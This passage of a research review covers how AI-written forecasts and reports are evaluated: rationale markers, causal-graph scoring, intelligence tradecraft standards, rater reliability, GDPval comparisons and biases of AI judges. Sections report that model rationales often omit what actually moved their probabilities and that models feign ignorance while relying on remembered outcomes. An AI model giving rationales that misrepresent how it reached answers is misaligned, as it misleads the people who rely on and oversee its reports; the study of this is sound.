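| 2025 study, per forecast | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 study, per forecaster | 0.46 | 0.33 |

In the tournament, the raters gave far too much credit for length. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated at 0.62 with its average rating but at −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. The raters also gave a lot of credit for citing facts, and they almost ignored extreme confidence, which was the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast after controlling for the other patterns. They often disagreed, and the average correlation between two people rating the same rationales was 0.33.

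The comparison put the raters at a disadvantage, though. The regression had been fitted to three earlier seasons to find which patterns went with accuracy, while the raters were applying a checklist and had not been asked to predict accuracy. GPT-4o was also given each forecast's probability, which the raters didn't have and which makes it much easier to spot a forecast that is overconfident or doesn't match its reasons. The gap per forecaster, 0.50 against 0.40, was based on only 141 people and could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

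In the 2025 study, human ratings did slightly better than the composite on single forecasts. The raters judged how helpful a rationale was for updating their own forecasts, which may have drawn their attention to things that affect accuracy. But the 42,809 rationales in that comparison covered only 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have shifted the result. These raters also tended strongly to rate longer rationales higher, with a correlation of 0.53 between the square root of the word count and the average rating.

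A long rationale takes a person time to write, so its length may reflect their effort. Forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24). A language model can write a thousand words as easily as fifty, so length is probably an even worse guide to the accuracy of an AI forecast.

### Separate scores for outcome, evidence and reasoning

*WorldReasoner* takes a different approach, comparing an AI system's reasoning with a reconstruction of what happened. The system forecasts a resolved question from a simulated date in the past and receives three main scores:

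- **Outcome:** the share of answers that were correct, along with Brier and log scores.
- **Evidence:** the share of the sources it cited that also appear in a collection assembled after the event.
- **Reasoning:** the share of "key events" that appear in its causal graph, a diagram that links dated events to the outcome.

To find the key events, another AI system reads articles published up to the resolution date and builds its own causal graph. It gives each event an impact and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the five events with the highest impact times confidence become the key events. The forecasting system gets credit for a key event if its graph contains an event with similar wording and a date within seven days.

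The researchers tested six models in six settings, using up to 120 questions per model. The simulated date was halfway through the forecasting period in all but the last two settings.

| Setting | Correct answers | Key events found | Relevant sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 58.7% | – | – |
| Own knowledge, with a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% | – |
| Search | 68.8% | – | 62.9% |
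| Search, with a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |
| Live web, with a causal graph | 88.8% | 10.5% | – |

Search clearly helped, but adding a causal graph to it reduced accuracy from 68.8% to 64.4%. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, though by only 0.001 for GPT-5.4. *WorldReasoner* concludes that building graphs helps a system recover key events but does not by itself lead to better answers. One explanation it offers is that even with a graph, the system still has to weigh conflicting events and turn them into a probability.

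The accuracy result is clearer than the claim about key events. The key-event score rose from 4.9% for graphs built without search to 9.8% for graphs built with it, which mainly shows the value of search. Systems that searched without building a graph have no score, because key events were marked from the graph, but they may have noticed just as many.

The three scores don't always rise together. Systems with live web access were right 88.8% of the time but found fewer key events than systems whose access to information stopped one day before resolution. The systems with live access could presumably read reports of the outcome, so they had little need to work out what led to it. Among systems with both search and a graph, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts were relevant, compared with 48.0% for incorrect ones. With search alone, the gap was only two percentage points.

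### Whether hindsight shows which events mattered

The reasoning score is reliable only if someone looking back can tell which events mattered and the AI system got the facts right. The system often got them wrong. Human annotators checked 492 of its events and accepted 68.3%. They rejected 23.0% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and could not decide on the remaining 8.7%. They did not check every causal link or impact score.

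For questions from Polymarket, *WorldReasoner* compares the reconstructed events with price movements. Their overall direction matched on 75.3% of 81 questions. This is weak support, because both tend to end up pointing towards the outcome. If a question resolves "no", the price falls towards zero, and a system that knows the answer will mostly find events that made "no" more likely. A stricter check compared each event with the price movement around it. The two matched in 59.7% of 278 cases, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

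Even an accurate reconstruction can be unfair to a good forecast. Some key events happen after the forecast date, so a system forecasting halfway through the period would have to predict them and date them to within a week. If an emergency law ends the dock strike, for example, that law would rank first in the reconstruction. A sensible forecast made two weeks earlier might have given such a law a 5% chance and concentrated on the negotiations, and it would receive little credit. The reconstruction is based on what led to the actual outcome, but a forecaster also has to consider other ways events could have gone.

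It is hard to judge how important an event was because nobody saw what would have happened without it. Researchers could test an event's importance in a simulated world such as Freeciv by removing the event and replaying the game. For real events, which can't be replayed, a low reasoning score may mean that the system overlooked something, or that it made a reasonable forecast and a less likely outcome occurred. *WorldReasoner* describes the score as a measure of agreement with hindsight, not proof that the reasoning was causally valid.

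### Whether the markers carry over to AI

Karvetski and colleagues tested their markers only on rationales written by people. Some of the markers may stop being useful for judging AI forecasts because nearly every AI rationale has them. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, trained an open model to forecast sharp rises in supply-chain disruption. The training rewarded the log score of the model's probabilities and gave no separate reward for its reasoning. On later questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.143 to 0.079. Always forecasting the historical rate would have scored 0.095.

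The model's reasoning also changed. An AI judge found that the model stated explicit base rates in 9% of rationales before training and 50% afterwards, and revised an initial estimate in 33% before and 100% afterwards. This suggests that a model can develop good reasoning habits as it becomes more accurate, even if no one asks for those habits. But a feature that appears in every rationale, as revision did after training, can't help a reader pick out the better forecasts.

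The judge also recorded only whether a habit was present, not whether the model had applied it correctly. In a published example, the trained model assumed a "random walk" and took this to mean that next month's expected change would equal last month's, but in an ordinary random walk the expected change is zero. This mistake led it to estimate a 35% chance of a sharp rise. It then tried an expected change of zero, which gave 16%, and settled on 30%. Its rationale would get credit for using an explicit forecasting model whether or not that forecasting model was right.

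Asking an AI system to follow good forecasting habits doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, compared 37 such prompts with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions. Telling the models to start from a base rate improved the Brier score by 0.011, which could easily be chance given the number of prompts tested. The only two prompts with clear effects made the forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from a prior probability and updating it on the evidence. It worsened the Brier score by 0.030 and moved the average forecast further from 50%, from 13 percentage points away to 20, so the models may have become more confident without having any new information. Current models might respond differently, though two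 early reasoning models did not benefit reliably from any prompt either.

Overconfidence may be the warning sign that carries over best. Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, among winning bots in fall 2025, the feature that most distinguished the better ones was a limit on how extreme a forecast could be (a correlation of 0.48). But an evaluator can see extreme probabilities without reading the rationales.

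A more basic difficulty is that an AI rationale may not describe how the system reached its forecast. People also justify their forecasts after the fact, but researchers can test an AI system by changing the evidence and running it again. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompt of a small model trained for forecasting. In 460 cases, this changed the model's stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those cases (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally would between runs. Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been noise, which the reasoning need not reflect.

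The model's rationales more often disclosed the influence of misleading evidence. When the researchers added a fake article, the model accepted and cited it on 81% of questions, and was influenced by it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. When a larger model from the same family had to answer without written reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For most questions, the rationale seems to have supported an answer the model would have given anyway. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

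A forecast with a tidy rationale can still come from a remembered answer. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on past events, instructing them to forecast as if they did not know the outcomes. Reasoning models produced the cleanest rationales, but their forecasts also differed most from those made when the outcomes were truly unknown.

When a system combines several agents' forecasts, as Bridgewater's does, no single agent's rationale explains the final number. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes a similar pattern on forecasting platforms, where the overall forecasts are good but the comments vary widely in quality.

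Developers can avoid some of this by making the written reasoning an input to the forecast. In *TimeOmni-o1* (2026), a system for forecasting series of numbers, the forecaster uses a written instruction that states how large the coming values should be. The researchers replaced this statement with five others, from lowest to highest, to see whether the forecast rose with them, and concluded that the instruction does influence the forecast. The odds multipliers proposed by Cao and colleagues would do something similar for yes-or-no questions, since the final probability follows from the listed factors.

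A client who can control a system's evidence can try a rougher test. They can remove the fact presented as decisive in the rationale, run the system several times, and see whether the average probability changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason probably had little to do with the forecast.

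## Expert review of analysis

Once enough questions have resolved, an evaluator can check whether well-reasoned forecasts were also more accurate. Most analysis is never checked this way, so someone has to read it and judge its quality. Intelligence agencies have had to do this for decades because their reports often concern foreign leaders' plans or hidden weapons programmes, and the truth may come out years later or never.

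### Nine standards for intelligence analysis

US agencies did not foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2002 they wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to the Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, Congress drew on the official inquiries into both failures when it passed a law requiring proper standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, set these out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under the revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysis must be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which require analysts to:

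1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods
2. express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgements
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements
4. consider alternative explanations and outcomes
5. show why the analysis matters to its reader and what it implies
6. argue clearly and logically
7. explain whether their judgements have changed since earlier reports
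8. make accurate judgements
9. use visual information where it helps

The rules on uncertainty are the most exact. For example, "likely" must mean a probability of 55–80%, and "very likely" 80–95%. Analysts must also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. An analyst might think a dock strike is likely to end within the month but have low confidence in that judgement, because the only evidence is three old strikes over other issues.

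Reviewers can apply ODNI's standard on accuracy even though they usually read a report before anyone knows the answer. ODNI defines the standard as the most accurate judgement possible on the information available, expressed clearly enough for someone to check later, so a report can meet it and still be mistaken. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong.

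### How consistently people apply the standards

Every agency must review its own reports against the directive, and ODNI has produced a rating scale for this. van Gelder (2019), who criticizes the scale, notes that the document describing it doesn't appear to be public. Most criteria have four levels, from "poor" to "excellent", with detailed conditions for each. The levels for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to measure how firmly analysts commit to their judgments.

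*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether different people using the scale would give the same report the same score. The team could find no earlier test of this. They recruited 15 humanities postgraduates with experience of marking essays. The raters spent two hours marking sample reports and arguing about the criteria until they agreed on how to apply them. They then separately scored 64 reports on four invented intelligence problems. The team left out the standard on changed judgements because none of the reports followed an earlier one.

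The team measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. The figure for a single rater was 0.366, which counts as poor. Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. If one rater has a reliability of r, a standard formula predicts that the average of k raters will have a reliability of

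kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.366, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen, close to the measured values of 0.608 and 0.897. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters per report. Even then, the 95% interval for three raters ran from 0.416 to 0.800, so some groups of three would be little more reliable than a single rater.

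Improving the scale can reduce the number of raters needed. Raters applied the criterion on visual information very inconsistently. When the team dropped it, three raters reached 0.759, while the full scale needed six raters to do as well.

Some raters complained of "box-ticking". One felt that reports gained marks just for putting information under separate headings, and another described a report that scored very well without answering the question. A report could earn a "fair" for stating a probability with no explanation, but one that tried to explain it and made a mistake lost marks, so analysts who know this may learn to explain less.

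High agreement wouldn't show that the scores were right either, and the team didn't test whether highly rated reports reached correct conclusions. Professional reviewers might be more consistent than these raters, but real intelligence problems are harder to assess than invented ones that come with all the necessary information.

### Gemini and Copilot on the same scale

John Borek and Seth Marcotte used ODNI's scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgements. They did best on considering alternatives, showing relevance, and arguing clearly and logically. The university published these findings without scores, so the size of the differences is unclear.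 If Borek and Marcotte did all the ratings, small differences may mean little, since pairs of raters in Marcoci and colleagues' test had a reliability of only about 0.5.

A careful reader can judge whether an argument holds, but usually can't tell from the text alone whether a source is reliable or whether a confident sentence is a fact or a guess. A well-argued report with poorly handled sources will therefore seem better than it is.

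### Agreement beyond chance

The intraclass correlation suits numerical marks. For verdicts such as "accept" or "reject", the simplest measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree. This can mislead, because two reviewers who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both reviewers kept their usual acceptance rates but gave their verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

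Suppose that two reviewers mark two sets of 100 AI-written reports, one mostly good and one mixed.

| | Mostly good set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 82 | 42 |
| Only the first reviewer accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second reviewer accepts | 8 | 8 |
| Both reject | 2 | 42 |
| Observed agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the mostly good set, each reviewer accepts 90 reports, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11. At least one reviewer rejects 18 of these reports, but both reject only two. This is a concern for anyone relying on a single reviewer to catch bad work, even though the reviewers agree on 84% of the reports.

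Kappa can be low even when reviewers are careful. When nearly all the reports are good, the few rejections may be borderline cases that sensible people disagree about. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw agreement and acceptance rates alongside kappa.

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and that rerunning the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Chance agreement would then be about 62.5%, so the observed 75% gives a kappa of only 0.33.

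### Blind comparisons with professionals' work

Reviewers may find it easier to compare two pieces of work than to mark each one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to test AI models on work from 44 occupations, including law, financial analysis and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on work they had done. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from a model and a person, and explained their choice. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons.

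The OpenAI team scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8% between experts, and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

Patwardhan and colleagues did not use kappa, which they considered less suitable for ordered scores like these, but some of the agreement they measured could still be due to chance. Two graders with the same overall mix of verdicts would agree at least 50% of the time if they gave those verdicts at random. On kappa's scale, the experts' agreement beyond chance is therefore at most about 0.42, and the same calculation gives about 0.31 for the automated grader. That is a quarter lower, a larger difference than the five-point gap in raw agreement suggests.

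The true figures are probably lower still, because weaker models lost most of their comparisons. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it that often at random would agree 78% of the time. The team found that graders agreed most on the weakest models and attributed this to experts easily telling those models' work from a professional's, but chance must also account for some of the agreement.

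A win rate also treats all losses alike, while experts can say how bad a loss was. A hospital would want to know how often a model makes dangerous errors, even if it wins most comparisons. The team asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 3% of its work as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. They rated roughly another quarter unfit for use, and in 23% of cases they preferred the model's work after all.

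Some of the experts' preferences may have concerned presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text but 46% on PDFs and 48% on slides. The Decoder concluded that neat formatting can win points when the content is no better. However, plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so they may have suited the model less. Patwardhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting faults, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of this gain is a real improvement, because clients also care about broken slides, but it does not show whether the analysis on a slide is sound.

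Models have improved since. In a 2026 update to *GDPval*, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons with experts, and several others passed 50%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs newer models on the same 220 tasks, but a panel of AI models compares them with one another, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In late November, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points and Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857, each with a margin of error of about 25 points. The points are Elo ratings, as in chess, and a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. This ranking shows which work AI judges prefer, so it can't replace the comparisons with human experts.

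### What the original researchers noticed

GDPval's tasks come with precise instructions, and a professional can finish most of them in a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents more open-ended work, the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had written for NeurIPS. One of each paper's authors then graded the agents' result as a conference reviewer would. The first question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted from what the model expects. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors.

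The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. An evaluator who counted completed steps would have been impressed, because the agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments, wrote code to reproduce every result and finished both papers. They did all of the engineering themselves, although the team had to fix a bug in the software that ran them, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

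The reviewers mostly objected to the agent's reasoning, choices and writing, rather than to missing steps. In the work on data drift, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied and that one of its measures might be circular. Both found the writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered. It took reviewers who knew the research questions to see that an experiment could run perfectly and still be the wrong one to run.

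The agents had an AI reviewer, which found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The experts knew which faults were fatal, but the AI reviewer listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewer's ratings were also more lenient, usually a "weak reject" for work that the experts rejected outright.

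Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions themselves, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these problems and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated the data-drift task with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw most of the same failures.

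Different reviewers can judge AI agents' research much more favorably. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers who read only the papers judged them at or near the level of a conference workshop. The two results don't conflict, because workshops have lower standards than the main NeurIPS conference and the agents were free to pick questions they could handle. But Fujimura's reviewers hadn't spent months on the same problem, and would have been less likely to notice a bad choice of experiment.

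### Whether panels and blind review help

The strongest reason to use experts is that they can object to problems nobody thought to put on a checklist. They can also judge whether a report is relevant to a particular decision, which a general scale handles poorly. The Cipher Brief criticizes Directive 203 for listing relevance to the decision maker only fifth among its nine tradecraft standards. The food importer with three days to choose another port needs a reviewer who knows about that deadline and will reject even a well-written report if it covers only the whole month.

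Experts are expensive, though. In GDPval, a review took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86, while doing the task took 404 minutes and cost $361. A panel of three reviewers would cost $258, nearly three quarters as much as having a professional do the work. If expert reviewers were as inconsistent as Marcoci and colleagues' raters, a panel would need about six of them to reach a reliability of 0.75 and would cost $516, more than the work itself. Such panels are affordable for testing a system on a sample of its reports, but not for checking every report it writes.

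Panels reduce disagreement only to the extent that reviewers make different mistakes. If they all give too much credit for length, as the human raters of forecasting rationales did, averaging their scores preserves the error and makes it look like a consensus. They may also share other biases, such as a distrust of unfamiliar methods. Averaging can also hide a serious flaw that only one reviewer noticed. Suppose one reviewer discovers that a report's main source doesn't exist and gives it 0 out of 3, while two others miss this and give it 3. The average is 2, which counts as "good" on ODNI's scale. Discussion might correct this, since the other two would probably change their scores once they knew. But a confident reviewer could also talk the others into a mistake, and Marcoci and colleagues left open whether discussion makes panels more reliable.

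Blind review is meant to stop reviewers from favouring or punishing AI work because of its source, but it is hard to do properly. GDPval removed model names from files, but OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Blinding also doesn't help with fluency, because good prose can sway reviewers who don't know who wrote it.

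Blind review also makes it easy for developers to report only their successes. AI-written papers take little effort to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that is accepted. If each of ten papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 65%. Kirgis and colleagues reported their failures too, including two trial runs whose papers they thought too poor to send to the original authors. But they had to give up blinding to get reviewers who knew the questions so well.

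A future test could keep most of both advantages by having the original authors grade a mixture of unlabelled papers on their question, some by agents and some by human researchers with the same six days and budget. The authors might still recognise the agents' papers by their style, but the human papers would show how harshly they mark anyone who approaches the question differently. If some of those papers were good, the test would also show whether the authors can recognise good work, which two rejections cannot show.

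## Rubrics and AI judges

Because expert panels are too expensive for routine use, evaluators often have an AI judge mark each report against a rubric and combine the marks into one score. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, use the usual formula, a weighted average:

S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

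Here v is the mark on a criterion and w is the weight of that criterion.

### How the weights pick the winner

The request to assess Japan's elderly consumer market produced two reports, one based on demand scenarios and the other on customer groups. Suppose an evaluator writes five criteria and gives each report these invented marks out of 100.

| Criterion | Scenario report | Customer-group report | Finance ministry's weight | Delivery company's weight |
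|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole period and every part of the request | 75 | 75 | 20% | 20% |
| States the population and assumptions behind each spending estimate | 100 | 50 | 30% | 15% |
| Shows how the conclusions change under other assumptions | 100 | 25 | 30% | 10% |
| Identifies groups of customers and what each would buy | 25 | 100 | 10% | 40% |
| Is easy to follow | 50 | 100 | 10% | 15% |

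With equal weights, both reports score 70. The ministry's weights put the scenario report ahead by 82.5 to 57.5, and the company's weights put the customer-group report ahead by 80 to 57.5. Both reports get the same mark on the first criterion, so it doesn't affect their ranking, whatever its weight.

Changing the weights can also change which system tops a published ranking. CompareDR, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, weights evidence and doing what the user asked at 30% each, and insight and readability at 20% each. With these weights, ChatGPT Deep Research leads LongCat by 83.08 to 82.62. LongCat is stronger on insight and weaker on readability, so moving five percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put it first. Several of the team work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, although the weights they chose put a competitor ahead.

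Good criteria are also hard to write. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) built a checklist for reports on cybersecurity alerts from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners, most of whose organisations had no written criteria. Two experienced reviewers then tried the draft on ten real reports. They agreed on whether a report met the criterion for just over 60% of the items, and the team reworded items on which they differed widely. Some items in the final list still combine several requirements. One covers whether the report identifies the device where the incident began, along with its role, importance and suspiciousness, so it is unclear how to mark a report that identifies only the device and its role.

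### General rubrics, specific rubrics and direct comparison

An evaluator can use one general rubric for all reports, write a new one for each question, or skip the rubric and ask which of two reports is better. Lv and colleagues tested all three approaches against experts' choices. They collected 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports, each pair answering the same question. For each pair, a majority vote of at least three experts decided which report was better. The experts came from a pool of 16, all with a master's degree or higher. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs and counted how often each approach matched the experts' choice on them.

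| Method | Matched the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 compares the two reports, with no rubric | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 marks each report separately, with no rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| A model trained on experts' choices writes a rubric for each question | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. But the team had already removed reports with obvious errors or poor organisation and kept the two best for each question, so a general rubric might still separate good reports from bad ones. With about 565 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so the three GPT-5 methods performed about equally well.

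Lv and colleagues trained the last model by having it write criteria and weights for a question, which a judge then used to mark both reports. The model received a reward if the report the experts preferred scored higher and a penalty if it didn't. It also received a reward when another AI judge rated the rubric coherent and complete. Training on that second reward alone gave 61.5%, so most of the improvement came from the experts' choices.

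CompareDR has 1,099 criteria for 40 questions. Language models drafted the criteria, and three members of the project team reviewed them. The judge, GPT-5.5, marks each report separately on whether it does what the user asked, compares reports in pairs on reasoning, synthesis and most aspects of readability, and uses both methods for evidence. One team member judged 80 pairs of unlabelled reports to provide the human reference.

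The full method matched 69 of this reviewer's 80 verdicts (86%). Using only the marks matched 62, and using only the comparisons matched 66. Asking GPT-5.5 which report was better matched 67, so the full method matched just two more, a difference that could easily be chance. The full method does give a developer a more detailed account of where a report falls short. It did not call a tie on any of the seven pairs that the reviewer judged to be ties.

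Wu and colleagues deliberately included pairs with large differences in quality, while Lv and colleagues kept only pairs close in quality. The higher score of CompareDR's judge, 86% against 65.7% for Lv and colleagues' learned rubrics, therefore doesn't show that the judge is better.

### Criteria from one report or from many

A rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem by deriving criteria from 3,079 Chinese financial reports by 64 institutions. They sorted the reports into 99 types and used language models to find the analytical questions that recur within each type. For reports on oil and gas producers, one such question is what gives a company an advantage over its rivals and whether that advantage can last. An AI report gets credit for comparing the company with named rivals on the same measures,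 but none for comparing it with an industry average.

The median expert report covered only 54% of the questions for its type. Wang and colleagues then had ten AI systems write reports on one task of each type, and recalculated the scores using only the criteria supported by the expert report the task came from. This changed the top system on half of the tasks.

Most of the instability on individual tasks comes from having fewer criteria rather than from relying on one expert's report. Random subsets with as many criteria as a single report supplies changed the top system on 45% of tasks, with most draws between 38% and 52%. The choice of source report seems to matter more for the overall ranking. With criteria from a single report, the ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with the full ranking, compared with 0.81 for random subsets. Part of that gap arises because single reports contain a larger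 share of the common questions. Using criteria from ten reports per type raised the correlation to 0.95.

RubricAtlas scores measure whether a report contains the required analyses, not whether they are correct. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, agreed on 85% of the individual checks for presence. Wang and colleagues also had them look for flaws in the arguments, such as overstated causal claims, but on these the judges agreed little more than chance would predict (a median kappa of 0.16 across ten types of flaw). When checking whether sources were qualified to support claims, DeepSeek flagged 341 cases and GPT-6-luna flagged 25, with only eight in common. This is a serious limitation because readers most need the judge when they can't check an argument themselves.

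### Order, length and style

AI judges can favour a text because of the order in which they see it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from that by 0.2 percentage points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested five 2026 models and found that order had little effect, at most six points.

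A judge that does well on short answers may do worse on other material. When Wu and colleagues compared judges on long reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed its verdict in 15.3% of cases when the order of the reports changed, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6.3%. In a smaller test, all 20 of Gemini's reversals on readability favoured the report it had read first. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small order bias in Norman and colleagues' test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a very strong one on summaries. Its verdicts in the two orders conflicted in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary both times.

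The standard correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. This doubles the number of judgments, but it cancels a steady preference for one position and shows which verdicts are close to guesses. According to *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges gave the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where swapping the order didn't change the verdict, and on only 47–51% of the others. Even the stable verdicts were wrong at least 31% of the time. Repeating a comparison in the same order measures random variation instead. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes two judges that changed some verdicts when rerun on identical material, although the same model won overall in all ten runs.

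Length bias has shrunk and may have changed direction. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, all five 2026 models switched to the other answer often enough to count as a bias. The judges had been told to ignore length, but marking down the padded answer may have been reasonable, since padding makes an answer less clear.

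In RubricAtlas, a report twice as long as another scored about six points higher on average with DeepSeek as the judge. Wang and colleagues tested whether length itself was responsible by adding 40% more text, either irrelevant or repeated. Scores did not detectably rise, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about three points. Longer reports probably scored higher mainly because they contained more of the required analyses. The ranking of models also depends on how length is corrected for. Claude Opus 5.5 remained first after a statistical adjustment, but in comparisons between reports of similar length it won 52% of the time, while GLM-5.3 won 60%.

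Emotional language and fake citations also swayed the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Tone had a much larger effect on a newer kind of judge that returns only a probability for each option and costs about 1/37 as much. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the accuracy of a typical judge of this kind from 99% to 42%.

Earlier research found that AI judges favour their own writing. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both a judge and a contestant in RubricAtlas. Adjusted for length, it favoured its own reports by 0.4 points relative to GPT-6-luna's marks, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.1. The interval includes zero, so this is not evidence of favouritism. But it also includes a bias of two points, which would be enough to reorder the middle of the table, where five systems were within 1.5 points of one another.

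### GPT-5 Pro and paid reviewers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, and publishes the results. Its reviewers rate each paper relative to other research, from 0 to 100 on seven criteria. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions and 45 of the same papers, with one prompt per paper and no web searches. The table gives rank correlations, which measure how closely two sets of ratings agree on the order of the papers.

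| Criterion | Two human reviewers | GPT-5 Pro and the human average | GPT-5 Pro's average rating, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

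The first two columns are not directly comparable, because an average of about two reviewers is less noisy than one reviewer's rating. Klotzbücher and colleagues correct for this in the overall score, which lowers GPT-5 Pro's 0.52 to 0.44, about the same as the humans' 0.43. They conclude that the model's ratings are comparable to an additional expert's. But the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.13 to 0.66.

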